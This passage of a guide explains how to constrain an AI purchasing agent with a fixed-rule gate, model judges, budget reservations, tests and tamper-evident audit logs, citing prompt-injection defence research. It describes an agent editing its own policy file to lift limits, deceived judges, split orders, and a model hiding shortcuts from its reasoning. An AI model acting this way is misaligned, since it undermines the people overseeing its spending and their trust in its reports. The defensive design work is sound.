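To keep orders moving, a programmer might let the gate skip the supplier check when the list of approved suppliers is temporarily unavailable. An attacker then only has to make the list unavailable to bypass the check. Malformed requests can also get through if the gate allows what it cannot read. In APort's contest, 173 refusals were for requests with missing or incorrect fields, most of them at the hardest level.

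Uchibeke's design refuses such requests by default, but operators can set it to allow them during development or while moving to a new system, and it logs when they do. Someone should check that this setting is off before the AI agent places real orders.

Failing closed also has a drawback. If the gate is down for a day, the workshop may run out of boards, or a complaint about a defective delivery may go out too late. Keller needs a way to place orders and send notices by hand under her own login, which is safer than letting the AI agent continue without checks.

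#### A policy that the model can edit

An AI agent that can change the policy file can raise the €2,000 threshold to €20,000 and then place an order that the gate correctly allows. This can happen without an attack. A coding agent might edit the file because the limit was preventing it from finishing a task. Claude Code has some protection against this. According to Anthropic's documentation, it does not automatically approve changes to certain protected locations unless the user can bypass permission checks in that session, and rules that forbid a tool apply even when the user bypasses those checks.

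People can weaken a policy too. Wu and colleagues separate a root policy from an operational policy, which can add to the root policy's restrictions but never remove any. In their example, the root policy allows transfers of up to 10,000 and the operational policy lowers the limit to 9,000. Similarly, the finance director could control the €5,000 limit, and Keller could lower it for a slow month but not raise it.

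An engineer can test for all four errors without using a model. The engineer uses the AI agent's account to try to order directly from the supplier, read the supplier's password and edit the policy, all of which should fail. The engineer then switches off the supplier list and sends an order, which should also fail.

### Fixed rules or a second model as judge

The alternative to fixed rules is a second model that judges whether each action fits the user's request. Anthropic uses such a model in Claude Code's auto mode, which stopped many more dangerous commands than human testers did. Anthropic reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested.

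A judge is attractive when nobody can list the permitted actions in advance. A coding agent may run thousands of different commands, and a command that is harmless in one folder can be disastrous in another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Bhattarai and Vu concede that a gate is difficult to design and that conservative rules will sometimes block legitimate work.

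However, a judge's error rate depends heavily on the task. Anthropic reported that in real use its judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions and missed 17% of those it should have stopped. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) independently tested it on 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go. These requests led to 253 actions. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others.

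Part of the problem was that the agent could also act by editing files, which the judge did not check. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the judge missed 70.3% of the unacceptable ones. The researchers chose difficult cases and used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current performance on ordinary work is probably much better. But a company that relied on the 17% figure could be badly wrong about its own tasks.

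Bhattarai and Vu object more generally that a hidden instruction that deceives the AI agent may also deceive a judge that reads the same text. A judge may also lack information about the company's limits. Uchibeke describes an agent with a $100 limit that tries to charge $500. The request looks normal to a judge, but a fixed rule refuses it every time. An external rule also still applies after the model changes. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that further training can remove controls inside a model, whereas controls on the platform around it can persist.

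For the furniture maker, fixed rules are clearly better for everything on the list of binding rules. Amounts, suppliers and approvals are easy to express exactly, and one bad order that gets through could cost thousands of euros. A judge can help by catching problems the rules don't check for, such as an order for 100 boards when the request was for 10. It should be able to stop or hold an order that the rules allow, but not release one that they refuse. Then, even if the judge is deceived, the company is no worse off than with the rules alone.

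The more false alarms this extra check raises, the more orders people have to review. The manufacturer with 1,000 orders a week sends out 940 small ones without human review. If nearly all of them are correct and the judge wrongly holds 0.4%, a person has to review about four extra orders a week. At 19.8%, it would be about 186, or more than nine hours of work at 3 minutes each. Both rates come from coding agents, so the manufacturer should first run the judge on past orders and count how many correct ones it would have held.

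## Write and test rules for amounts, sequences and purpose

A program can't fill in what the furniture maker's mandate leaves out, as a person would. If the €5,000 limit includes VAT, the gate would refuse a €4,800 order, because it comes to €5,760 at a 20% rate. If "per week" means Monday to Sunday, the AI agent could spend €12,000 on Sunday and another €12,000 on Monday. Someone has to settle such points before anyone writes the policy. Keller decides that the limits exclude VAT but include delivery, and that a week means the last seven days.

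### The mandate as a policy

The policy has three outcomes. ALLOW lets the action go ahead, REFUSE stops it, and HOLD keeps it waiting until Keller has decided.

```text
POLICY purchasing, version 1

Any action not listed here: REFUSE

Every action:
  REFUSE if the mandate is revoked or the date is after 30 June 2027
  REFUSE if a fact needed below is missing

ask_price:
  REFUSE if the workshop request is not open
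  ALLOW

place_order:
  total = quantity × current list price + delivery
  REFUSE if the workshop request is not open
  REFUSE if the supplier is not approved
  REFUSE if the quantity is not a whole number above 0
  REFUSE if total > €5,000
  REFUSE if spent + reserved + total > €12,000 (last 7 days)
  HOLD   if all orders for this request exceed €2,000
  HOLD   if all orders for this request exceed the quantity requested
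  ALLOW

sign_contract:
  total = price over the full term + delivery
  apply every REFUSE line from place_order
  REFUSE if the term is over 12 months or renews automatically
  HOLD

send_forecast, reject_goods, end_contract:
  HOLD
```

The gate reads the lines from the top and stops at the first one that applies. The REFUSE lines come first so that an approval cannot override them. If the €2,000 line came before the €5,000 line, Keller could receive a €6,000 order and approve it.

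The two HOLD lines for orders are stricter than the mandate because they count everything the AI agent has ordered for the same workshop request, so the agent can't avoid review by splitting an order into parts below €2,000. When Keller refuses an order, the request closes, and the agent can't try again with another supplier. These lines work only if a workshop employee enters the item and quantity in a form that the model cannot edit.

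### The weekly-total case

The AI agent proposes three orders of €4,800 in one week, each for a different workshop request. Each order is below €5,000, so a rule that checks only the current order would pass all three on to Keller. To apply the weekly rule, the gate needs a record of earlier orders. It then calculates running totals of €4,800, €9,600 and €14,400, and refuses the third order.

A record alone is not enough if the furniture maker runs two copies of the agent. Suppose the first order has gone out and both copies then propose an order for €4,800 at the same moment:

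| Step | Gate only checks the total | Gate checks and reserves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First order has gone out | €4,800 spent | €4,800 spent |
| Copy A proposes €4,800 | €9,600, passes | €9,600, passes; €4,800 reserved |
| Copy B proposes €4,800 | Still reads €4,800 spent, so €9,600, passes | €14,400, refused |
| Keller approves what she receives | €14,400 spent, €2,400 over the limit | €9,600 spent |

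Keller's approval doesn't prevent the overspending in the middle column, because both requests on her screen show a weekly total of €9,600. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the same failure with two purchasing agents that share permission to buy one item. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two.

To prevent this, the gate reserves the money as part of the check:

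```text
In one indivisible step:
  if spent + reserved + total > €12,000: REFUSE
  otherwise: reserved = reserved + total
```

A database can do this by locking the weekly total while it handles one order. Copy B's check then has to wait until copy A's reservation is in the record.

The gate must reserve the money before it asks Keller. Her answer may take hours, and meanwhile several orders could be waiting that are each affordable alone but not together. What happens to the reservation depends on the outcome:

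- If Keller approves and the supplier accepts, the €4,800 moves from "reserved" to "spent".
- If Keller refuses, or has not answered by the end of the working day, the gate cancels the order and releases the money.
- If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the supplier accepted, the money stays reserved until someone finds out.

The last rule is easy to get wrong because a failed connection looks like a failed order. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a case in which every calculation looked right, yet agents carried out three actions under an authorisation for two. Its safe version keeps the reservation charged until the outcome is known. *Agent libOS* (2026) releases a reservation if the action definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum.

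*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that this method keeps spending within the budget, however many agents share it and however often they retry. The proof shows that spent + reserved ≤ budget always holds. It holds at the start, a new reservation goes through only if it would still hold afterwards, and completing an order moves money from reserved to spent. The theorem covers one budget at a time, so all workshop requests have to draw on the same weekly total. The gate also has to reserve the most an order could cost. Otherwise, a delivery charge the supplier adds later could take the total over the limit.

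Reservations can block useful work. While two orders for €4,800 await approval, only €2,400 is left for everything else that week, so reservations should lapse if Keller does not answer. The company could instead give each copy of the agent a fixed €6,000. But once each had placed one order for €4,800, neither could spend more than another €1,200, although the company would still have €2,400. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets, tests both designs and describes locking and reserving as what a careful operator would write.

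Repeated orders need another safeguard. In *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), a retry recovers the existing reservation or receipt instead of creating a new one. That works when a program resends an identical order, but Zhou and Zhang point out that a model may react to a timeout by changing the quantity, splitting the order or switching to another tool, so the new attempt lacks the old identifier. The furniture maker's quantity rule covers this if it also counts orders whose outcome is unknown. If 40 boards may already be on their way, another 40 for the same request must wait for Keller.

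### Rules for single calls and for past events

Researchers have tested several ways to write and enforce such policies, many of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking with prompt injection attacks.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and inputs. It applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and refuses any call that matches no rule. A model drafts the rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more, but fixed code enforces them. The rules could express "at most €5,000 per order" but not the weekly limit, because each rule applies to only one call at a time.

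*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) divides each rule into a trigger, a check and a response. In its example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, the check tests whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, the user has to confirm the transfer. Other possible responses are to stop, take a different action set in advance, or have the model reconsider. A developer writes the check as an ordinary function, so it can also use what happened earlier in the task.

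Other systems base their rules on past events. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that keeps a graph of which events depended on which earlier ones. In its example, the system blocks an agent from sending an email because the email depends on both untrusted text and secret data. A similar rule could stop the purchasing agent from sending one timber supplier a message based on another supplier's confidential quotation.

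### A policy for one task

A fixed policy has to allow everything the AI agent may ever need to do. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a model write a new policy for each task before the agent reads anything from outside. The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so hidden text in a quotation cannot influence the initial policy. Fixed code then enforces the policy.

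A Sapien policy describes the permitted order of calls and can refer to earlier results. For the 40 boards, a simplified version could be:

```text
get_prices(item = board), once or more; call the results "offers"
then place_order(item = board, quantity = 40,
                 supplier and price as in "offers"), once
```

This would stop the order for 400 boards, a second order for 40, and an order at a price no supplier had quoted. It would not enforce the weekly limit, since each policy covers a single task, so the furniture maker would still need its general policy and the shared record of spending.

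A task such as "do the items on my list" can't be specified in advance, so Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and has the model fill it once the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence that part of the policy.

### Authority that needs evidence and is used up

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also has a model write down the permitted actions before the agent reads outside data. Its "contract" adds where each important value must come from. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the amount and recipient must come from that bill. When the agent proposes the payment, fixed code traces both values to their source, checks that earlier steps are complete and issues a single-use certificate for exactly this payment. The system then compares the actual result with the certificate before it counts the step as done.

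To test these checks separately from the model, Liao and colleagues submitted 82 improper actions directly to the gate. The actions used a value from the wrong source, exceeded the permitted scope, came too early or repeated an earlier action. The full system rejected all 82. When they kept the contract but removed the checks on each action, the system rejected only 11.4%. It rejected none of the repeated actions, so a program must count orders to enforce a written limit on their number.

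### What the tests found

| System | Test | Without the system | With the system | Legitimate tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% succeeded | Roughly unchanged |
| AgentSpec | Hazardous instructions to an agent with a robotic arm | Agent carried out 0% to 78.57%, depending on the hazard | 0% | 54.26%, down from 58.62% |
| Sapien | AgentDojo, assuming the attacker controls the agent | No attacks blocked; 82.7% to 86.8% with a plain list of permitted tools | 93.2% to 95.2% blocked | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 |
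| TraceGrant | AgentDojo | 9.64% of attacks succeeded | 0% | 80.71%, down from 85.28% |

These rows can't be used to rank the systems, because they measure different things. The Progent and TraceGrant figures cover attacks that succeeded against a particular model, and a model ignores many attacks even without added protection. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy left any way to reach the attacker's goal, so their figure of 5% to 7% unblocked attacks measures the policy alone.

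The results also depend on the test. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks misuse tools that the task needs, Sapien blocked only 64.6% of attacks, compared with 32.4% for a list of permitted tools. Liao and colleagues tested Progent and AgentSpec on AgentDojo with the same newer model they used for TraceGrant. With Progent, 1.52% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 73.62% of legitimate tasks, compared with 85.28% without a defence, so Progent substantially reduced useful work in this test. With AgentSpec, 2.54% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 55.84% of legitimate tasks. Liao and colleagues were testing competitors to their own system, using the competitors' published settings, and better-fitted rules might have done better.

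For the furniture maker, a lost task means that someone has to place the order by hand, which is a small inconvenience compared with letting an attack through. The tests used attacks or dangerous instructions, so none of these figures measures how often a policy would catch an honest error such as an extra zero.

### An allowed act for the wrong reason

The order for 400 boards is within every spending limit in the policy. The gate holds it only because it costs more than €2,000 and exceeds the workshop's request for 40. If the workshop employee had typed 400 in the request by mistake, the order would match it and the quantity line would not flag the error. If the request said "enough boards for the spring tables", there would be no number to compare with the order.

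A policy can check a proposed action against other records, but it can't establish that those records describe what the workshop needs. Adding more permitted or forbidden acts to the policy does not change this. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien does not check whether the user's request is correct. If someone asks it to delete the wrong file, the deletion is within the task.

In Sapien's tests, 82.1% of the attacks that got through on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning that fixed code could not judge, such as the content of a message the agent was allowed to send. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to favour one valid product over another. An approved timber supplier could use such an attack to win orders at higher prices without breaking any rule in the furniture maker's policy.

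False information in a genuine document is even harder to guard against. Liao and colleagues selected 100 high-risk cases and gave attackers full knowledge of TraceGrant's design, and two attacks succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had changed the bank account number. TraceGrant correctly established that the number came from the right file. In the other, a landlord's notice contained a new rent and a new account number. The contract required evidence for the amount but not for the recipient, which was an optional field.

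The furniture maker could still reduce the damage by having the gate hold any order for more than twice the usual quantity of an item, even if the order matches the request. This rule would catch the employee's typing error, but it would also delay some genuine large orders. Most of the remaining protection comes from the spending limit, since an order that nobody reviews can cost at most €2,000. Whether the company must legally pay for such an order depends largely on what the supplier knew.

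### What the survey still finds weak

Zhou and Zhang compare recent systems across the whole path from a user's request to its effect. Several of the weaknesses they find would affect a purchasing policy even if all its rules were right:

- A restriction can disappear between systems. In their example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The credential for the mail service, however, only says that the agent may send mail, so the service would also accept a message to Bob.
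- A tool can change without its name or inputs changing. A supplier's ordering service might begin to renew contracts automatically, and the gate would not notice.
- Services differ in what they can undo. Some can cancel a submitted order or report whether it succeeded, but others can't. If the timber supplier's system cannot report an order's status, a reservation may stay open until someone telephones.
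- Ordinary tests miss unused permissions. If no test order ever goes to an unapproved supplier, nobody learns that the gate would have allowed it.

The survey therefore recommends tests that deliberately cause timeouts, withdraw permissions and send competing requests.

### A test plan

The furniture maker can run these tests without a model, on a copy of the purchasing service connected to a fake supplier. Someone other than the policy's author should use the mandate to write the expected results. Unless the table shows otherwise, the tests assume that the supplier is approved, the AI agent has spent nothing that week, and each order matches its own open request.

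| Test | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Order for €2,000.00, then one for €2,000.01 | Allow, then hold |
| Order for €5,000.00, then one for €5,000.01 | Hold, then refuse |
| Order for €5,000 after spending €7,000, and again after spending €7,000.01 | Hold, then refuse |
| Contract for 12 months, then one for 12 months and a day | Hold, then refuse |
| Order on 30 June 2027, then one on 1 July | Allow, then refuse |
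| Quantity of 0, −40 or blank | Refuse |
| Same order again with the same number | No new order; the gate returns the first result |
| Same order again with a new number | Hold, because it exceeds the request |
| Two orders for €4,800 at once, after spending €4,800 | Hold one, refuse the other |
| Twenty orders for €1,000 at once | Allow exactly 12 |
| Supplier accepts, but its confirmation never arrives | The money stays reserved and no second order goes out |
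| Keller removes the supplier while an order awaits approval | Refuse |
| Supplier raises the price from €12 to €13 after Keller approves 200 boards | Hold again, now at €2,600 |
| Unapproved supplier with almost the same name as an approved one | Refuse |
| Policy file missing, empty or unreadable | Refuse everything, including price enquiries |

*Concordat* (2026), which describes software for coordinating AI agents, reports a fault similar to the negative quantity described above. One version let an agent increase its own budget by passing a negative amount to another agent. The same version kept running after the dollar budget ran out. The developers fixed both faults in the next release.

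Tests of simultaneous orders need many runs, because the error appears only when two checks overlap. A tester can make an overlap more likely by adding a short pause between the check and the reservation. If the check and the reservation form one indivisible step, the pause will slow the orders but not change the result.

Before the AI agent starts work, the company should also run several months of its own past orders through the policy. If the gate would have refused or held many correct orders, Keller will soon face pressure to loosen the rules.

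A policy can pass every test and still be incomplete. Liao and colleagues had two annotators prepare reference contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks. None of the model's contracts was more permissive than its reference, and five were too strict. Yet the attack through the landlord's notice succeeded because a contract left out the recipient. The people who write the expected results can overlook the same field that the policy's author overlooked.

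### Reviewing changes to the policy

Reviewers should separate policy changes that permit less from those that permit more. Progent does this automatically, using a program called a solver to look for any tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If the solver finds none, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise, it needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

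The furniture maker can apply the same division by hand. As with the €5,000 limit, Keller may tighten the policy herself, but the finance director has to approve anything that permits more:

- Raising the €2,000 threshold to €2,500 permits more, although the €5,000 maximum stays the same, because more orders would go out without review.
- Deleting a REFUSE or HOLD line permits more, even though the policy becomes shorter.
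- Adding an approved supplier permits more without changing a word of the policy, so changes to the supplier list need the same review.
- Replacing "last 7 days" with "calendar week" permits more, as the Sunday and Monday example shows. Progent's solver compares rules for single calls, so it would not be the right tool for this change.

A model can draft the new rule, but a person should read it closely. Wang and colleagues had a model write rules for a coding agent, which caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some of the rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. In the robot tests, a model turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

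Before a rule change takes effect, the company reruns the whole test plan and runs the last month's orders through both the old and new rules. The reviewer gets a list of the orders whose outcome would change, which is easier to judge than a line of code. If raising the threshold to €2,500 would have let 14 more orders go out unreviewed, the finance director can look at those 14. The company should keep the old rules ready in case the new ones block work they should allow.

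A change at a supplier can require a review even if the furniture maker has changed nothing. Keller should repeat the tests when a supplier updates its ordering service, starts charging for delivery, or begins selling boards in packs of ten. With packs of ten, a quantity of 40 could mean 400 boards.

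## Keep records that show who authorised what

If 400 boards arrive when the workshop asked for 40, someone has to find out whether the model added a zero, Anna Keller approved the wrong figure or the supplier sells in packs of ten. An audit log records actions, authority and decisions so that others can later check what happened. The furniture maker can design one by starting from the questions a court, an auditor or a customer would ask.

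| Question | What the log has to contain |
| --- | --- |
| Who gave the authority? | The mandate, its owner, the AI agent's identifier and the token's serial number |
| What was the AI agent told? | The workshop's request, the prompt, the documents it read and the model version |
| What did it propose? | The tool call exactly as the model produced it |
| Which rule allowed it? | The policy version, the lines that applied, the facts the gate used and any approval |
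| What did the system execute? | The message it sent, and when |
| What did the counterparty receive? | The supplier's confirmation, including the quantity and unit |

The log needs both the tool call and the message to the supplier, because an error can arise between them. It also needs both the prompt and the model's output, because running the prompt again may produce a different order, or the provider may have withdrawn the model. Passwords and access tokens should stay out of the log, because a token's serial number is enough to identify it.

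### One complete entry

Suppose Keller approved the order for 400 boards by mistake. The purchasing service writes a short entry at each step, and it writes the first one before it contacts the supplier, so a crash can't erase the whole history. Once the supplier has answered, the service writes a complete entry. Fingerprints are shortened here:

```json
{
  "entry": 1188,
  "authority": {
    "principal": "furniture.example",
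    "mandate": "purchasing, expires 2027-06-30",
    "mandate_owner": "anna.keller",
    "agent": "spiffe://furniture.example/purchasing-agent",
    "token": "tok-7731"
  },
  "instructions": {
    "request": "W-0417: 40 boards",
    "model": "example-model-4.1",
    "prompt_hash": "b81c...07e2",
    "documents": ["S-014 price list, 1 December 2026"]
  },
  "proposal": {
    "time": "2026-12-07T09:12:03Z",
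    "call": "call_0417",
    "tool": "place_order",
    "supplier_id": "S-014",
    "item": "board",
    "quantity": 400,
    "unit_price_eur": 12
  },
  "decision": {
    "time": "2026-12-07T09:12:04Z",
    "policy": "purchasing, version 1",
    "list_price_eur": 12,
    "delivery_eur": 0,
    "total_eur": 4800,
    "spent_and_reserved_before_eur": 0,
    "result": "HOLD",
    "lines": ["request total over €2,000", "quantity over request"]
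  },
  "approval": {
    "by": "anna.keller",
    "time": "2026-12-07T09:12:15Z",
    "screen_hash": "44fa...d310",
    "grant": "G-0093"
  },
  "execution": {
    "time": "2026-12-07T09:12:16Z",
    "order_no": "PO-2026-0391",
    "message_hash": "e07b...519c"
  },
  "counterparty": {
    "time": "2026-12-07T09:12:19Z",
    "confirmation": "S-014/88213",
    "confirmed": "400 single boards, €4,800"
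  },
  "previous_hash": "5d20...c9a4"
}
```

The entry rules out the explanation about packs of ten. It shows that the workshop asked for 40 boards, the model proposed 400, the gate held the order and Keller released it 11 seconds later. Her decision may embarrass her, and the supplier could use it to argue that the furniture maker accepted the order knowingly. But without the entry, the furniture maker could not prove that the workshop wanted only 40.

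Writing this entry exposes a small flaw in the policy. The gate stops at the first line that applies, so it would normally give only the €2,000 line as its reason for holding the order. It should also check the remaining HOLD lines and show Keller every one that applies. Keller might then have noticed "quantity over request".

The long texts, such as the prompt and the screen Keller saw, belong in a separate store, and the entry contains only their hashes. A hash is the kind of fingerprint the gate uses to tie an approval to one exact order.

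### A chain that exposes changes

An administrator who wanted to protect Keller could change €4,800 to €480 in the log. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry's content and the previous hash, so this edit would affect every later hash.

A toy hash chain can be checked by hand. To get each new hash, you multiply the previous hash by 31, add the amount of the order in euros, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 0.

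| Entry | Order | Original hash | Hash after someone changes entry two to €480 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €480 | 480 | 480 |
| 2 | €4,800 | 737 | 405 |
| 3 | €1,200 | 119 | 794 |

For entry two, 480 × 31 + 4,800 is 19,680, which leaves a remainder of 737. If the administrator changes only the amount, the stored hash is still 737, but anyone who recalculates it gets 405. If the administrator also replaces 737 with 405, the calculation for entry three no longer gives 119.

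The toy version is easy to cheat. Changing €4,800 to €3,803 leaves the hash at 737 because the amounts differ by exactly 997. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, which covers the whole entry and produces a 64-character value. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

A careful administrator could still recalculate all the later hashes, making the chain consistent throughout and ending it with 794. To detect this, someone outside the administrator's control must already hold the original 119. The furniture maker could send the latest hash and the number of entries to its auditor every evening. The number matters because deleting the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Until the evening, the administrator can rewrite that day's entries unnoticed, so a company with only a few orders a day may prefer to send the hash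 after each order.

A commercial timestamping service can do the same job. Under EU law, a "qualified" electronic timestamp comes from a supervised provider, and courts presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed since. The service needs only the hash, so it never sees what the furniture maker buys.

A hash chain can't show an action that nobody logged. If the AI agent ordered boards through a browser instead of the purchasing service, the order would be missing from the log but the chain would still be intact. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. If the purchasing service recorded 40 boards but sent the supplier an order for 400, every hash would still match.

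The furniture maker can look for missing and false entries by comparing the log with records it does not write, especially suppliers' invoices and bank statements. The purchasing service should send an order only after writing its first log entry for that order.

### Why the model's reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they produce a tool call. For the 400 boards, this text might be "the supplier sells in packs of ten, so I need 400", and an investigator would know at once to check the price list. The reasoning is therefore worth storing where the provider makes it available.

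The model's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted. The reasoning is more text from the same model, and no mechanism guarantees that it describes the process that produced the tool call. Hidden instructions in a quotation could influence both the reasoning and the tool call, and some providers supply only a summary of the reasoning.

Training can also change what a model writes about its actions without changing the actions to match. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model had become more honest.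 Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

These figures come from a single training run, so they don't indicate how often a purchasing agent would conceal something. But even at the lower figure, about one shortcut in nine left no trace in the reasoning. A deployer usually can't tell how its provider trained the model, so it should ask whether the provider penalises reasoning.

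The log should therefore record the rule that the gate applied as the reason for an order, and label the model's reasoning as something like "model's own account". If investigators suspect that hidden text in a quotation affected an order, they can run the same request 20 times with the text and 20 times without it, on a copy of the system that can't place orders. If the quantity is usually 400 with the text and 40 without it, that difference is much better evidence of the cause than anything the model wrote.

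### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has three articles on logs, all of which concern "high-risk" systems:

- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer to monitor the system.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control.
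- Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep the logs under its control.

The provider and deployer must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. If the provider hosts the AI agent, the deployer may control very few of the logs, so its contract with the provider should give it the right to download them.

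High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and credit checks on individuals. Buying timber is not on the list, but Annex III does cover some systems that evaluate people in working relationships or help decide whether to end those relationships. If the furniture maker's AI agent scored self-employed carpenters, it might be covered. If the provider had not intended the agent for that use, Article 25 could also make the furniture maker the legal provider, adding a provider's duties to those it already has.

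The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed all three articles. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. The duties for Annex III systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| High-risk system | When Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) apply |
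| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider can keep selling an older type of system without meeting the new duties if it lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline and the design stays the same. Providers of AI agents often replace the underlying model, so they could lose this exemption quickly if a new model counts as a significant change.

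The logging rules apply differently to machinery, such as a furniture maker's computer-controlled saws. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes machinery among the products with the August 2028 date. But the regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the logging articles don't apply directly. Cuatrecasas notes that the European Commission must instead add the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems to the machinery rules by that date.

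Anyone drafting a compliance plan can check the current wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the text of the Act.

Article 12 requires much less than the entry above. It doesn't require a hash chain, and for most systems it doesn't specify which fields to record, so a log could comply without showing who authorised an order. Six months, the legal minimum for keeping logs, is also short for a contract dispute, because the supplier could sue over the boards years later, when the log might no longer exist.

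### Keeping records and protecting personal data

The GDPR, however, allows a company to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. The log contains Keller's name and the speed of her decisions, and the prompts may contain much more. For example, if a self-employed carpenter wrote that a delivery would be late because he was having an operation, the AI agent's prompt would include information about his health.

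The right to have data erased has exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims, which narrows the conflict. Keller could not normally demand that the furniture maker delete her approval of a €4,800 order while the supplier can still sue. The carpenter has a much better case for erasure, since nobody needs the details of his operation to prove who ordered boards.

A hash chain makes deletion harder, because removing a name from an old entry changes its hash and looks like tampering. The furniture maker should put personal details in the separate store and only their hashes in the chain. It can later delete the carpenter's email without changing the entry.

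An ordinary hash doesn't hide short, predictable data such as a name, because anyone could hash all the employees' names and see which one matches. The purchasing service should add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and store the number with the text. Once the service deletes both the text and the number, the remaining hash no longer reveals the name, and the chain still passes its check. The entry above includes Keller's name to make it easier to read. A real log could use a random identifier for her and keep the list of names elsewhere.

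Different records can then have different deadlines. This schedule assumes that the furniture maker is in Germany:

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log entries, orders and confirmations | 6 years from the end of the year | German commercial law requires this for business letters, which include orders |
| Prompts, documents and model reasoning | 12 months | Covers the longest contract the mandate allows |
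| Anything relevant to a dispute | Until the dispute ends | The company may need it as evidence |

If the supplier sues in the third year, the 12-month limit on keeping prompts means the furniture maker can show what the model proposed but not the full text that led to it. The company could keep prompts for longer when an order needed Keller's approval, because those orders are few and involve larger sums.

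The company must switch off automatic deletion for the affected records as soon as it expects a dispute. US federal courts can sanction a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit.

The company should also decide who may read the log and for what purposes. The finance director can use approval times to find out whether Keller receives too many requests. Using them to assess her performance is a different purpose and needs its own legal justification.

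### Using the log in a US court

If the timber supplier were American, the furniture maker might have to use its log in a US federal court. It would first have to show that the log is authentic, meaning that the log is what the furniture maker says it is. This standard is low. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can describe the system that produced the record and show that it gives accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person do this in a written certificate instead of in testimony. Rule 902(14) allows the same kind of certificate for copies of electronic data, which specialists usually verify by comparing hashes.

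The other common objection is hearsay, which concerns statements that people made outside court. Judges generally don't apply it to a time or total that a computer recorded automatically. It could apply to Keller's approval, which is a human statement, but the furniture maker could introduce the approval as a routine business record, and the supplier could use it against the furniture maker as the company's own statement.

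None of this ensures that an AI system's conclusions are reliable. If an expert witness relies on such a system, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap when the witness is not an expert (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). For example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

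Proposed Rule 707 was meant to fill this gap, but it is not in force. The judiciary published a first version for comment in August 2025. It would have applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same content would count as expert testimony coming from a person. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises the main objections:

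- A lawyers' association, the American Association for Justice, feared that the rule would make it harder to use ordinary records such as location data and surveillance footage.
- Others pointed to the cost of technical experts, which would favour wealthy parties.
- The Department of Justice considered the rule unnecessary because Rule 702 already covered such evidence.

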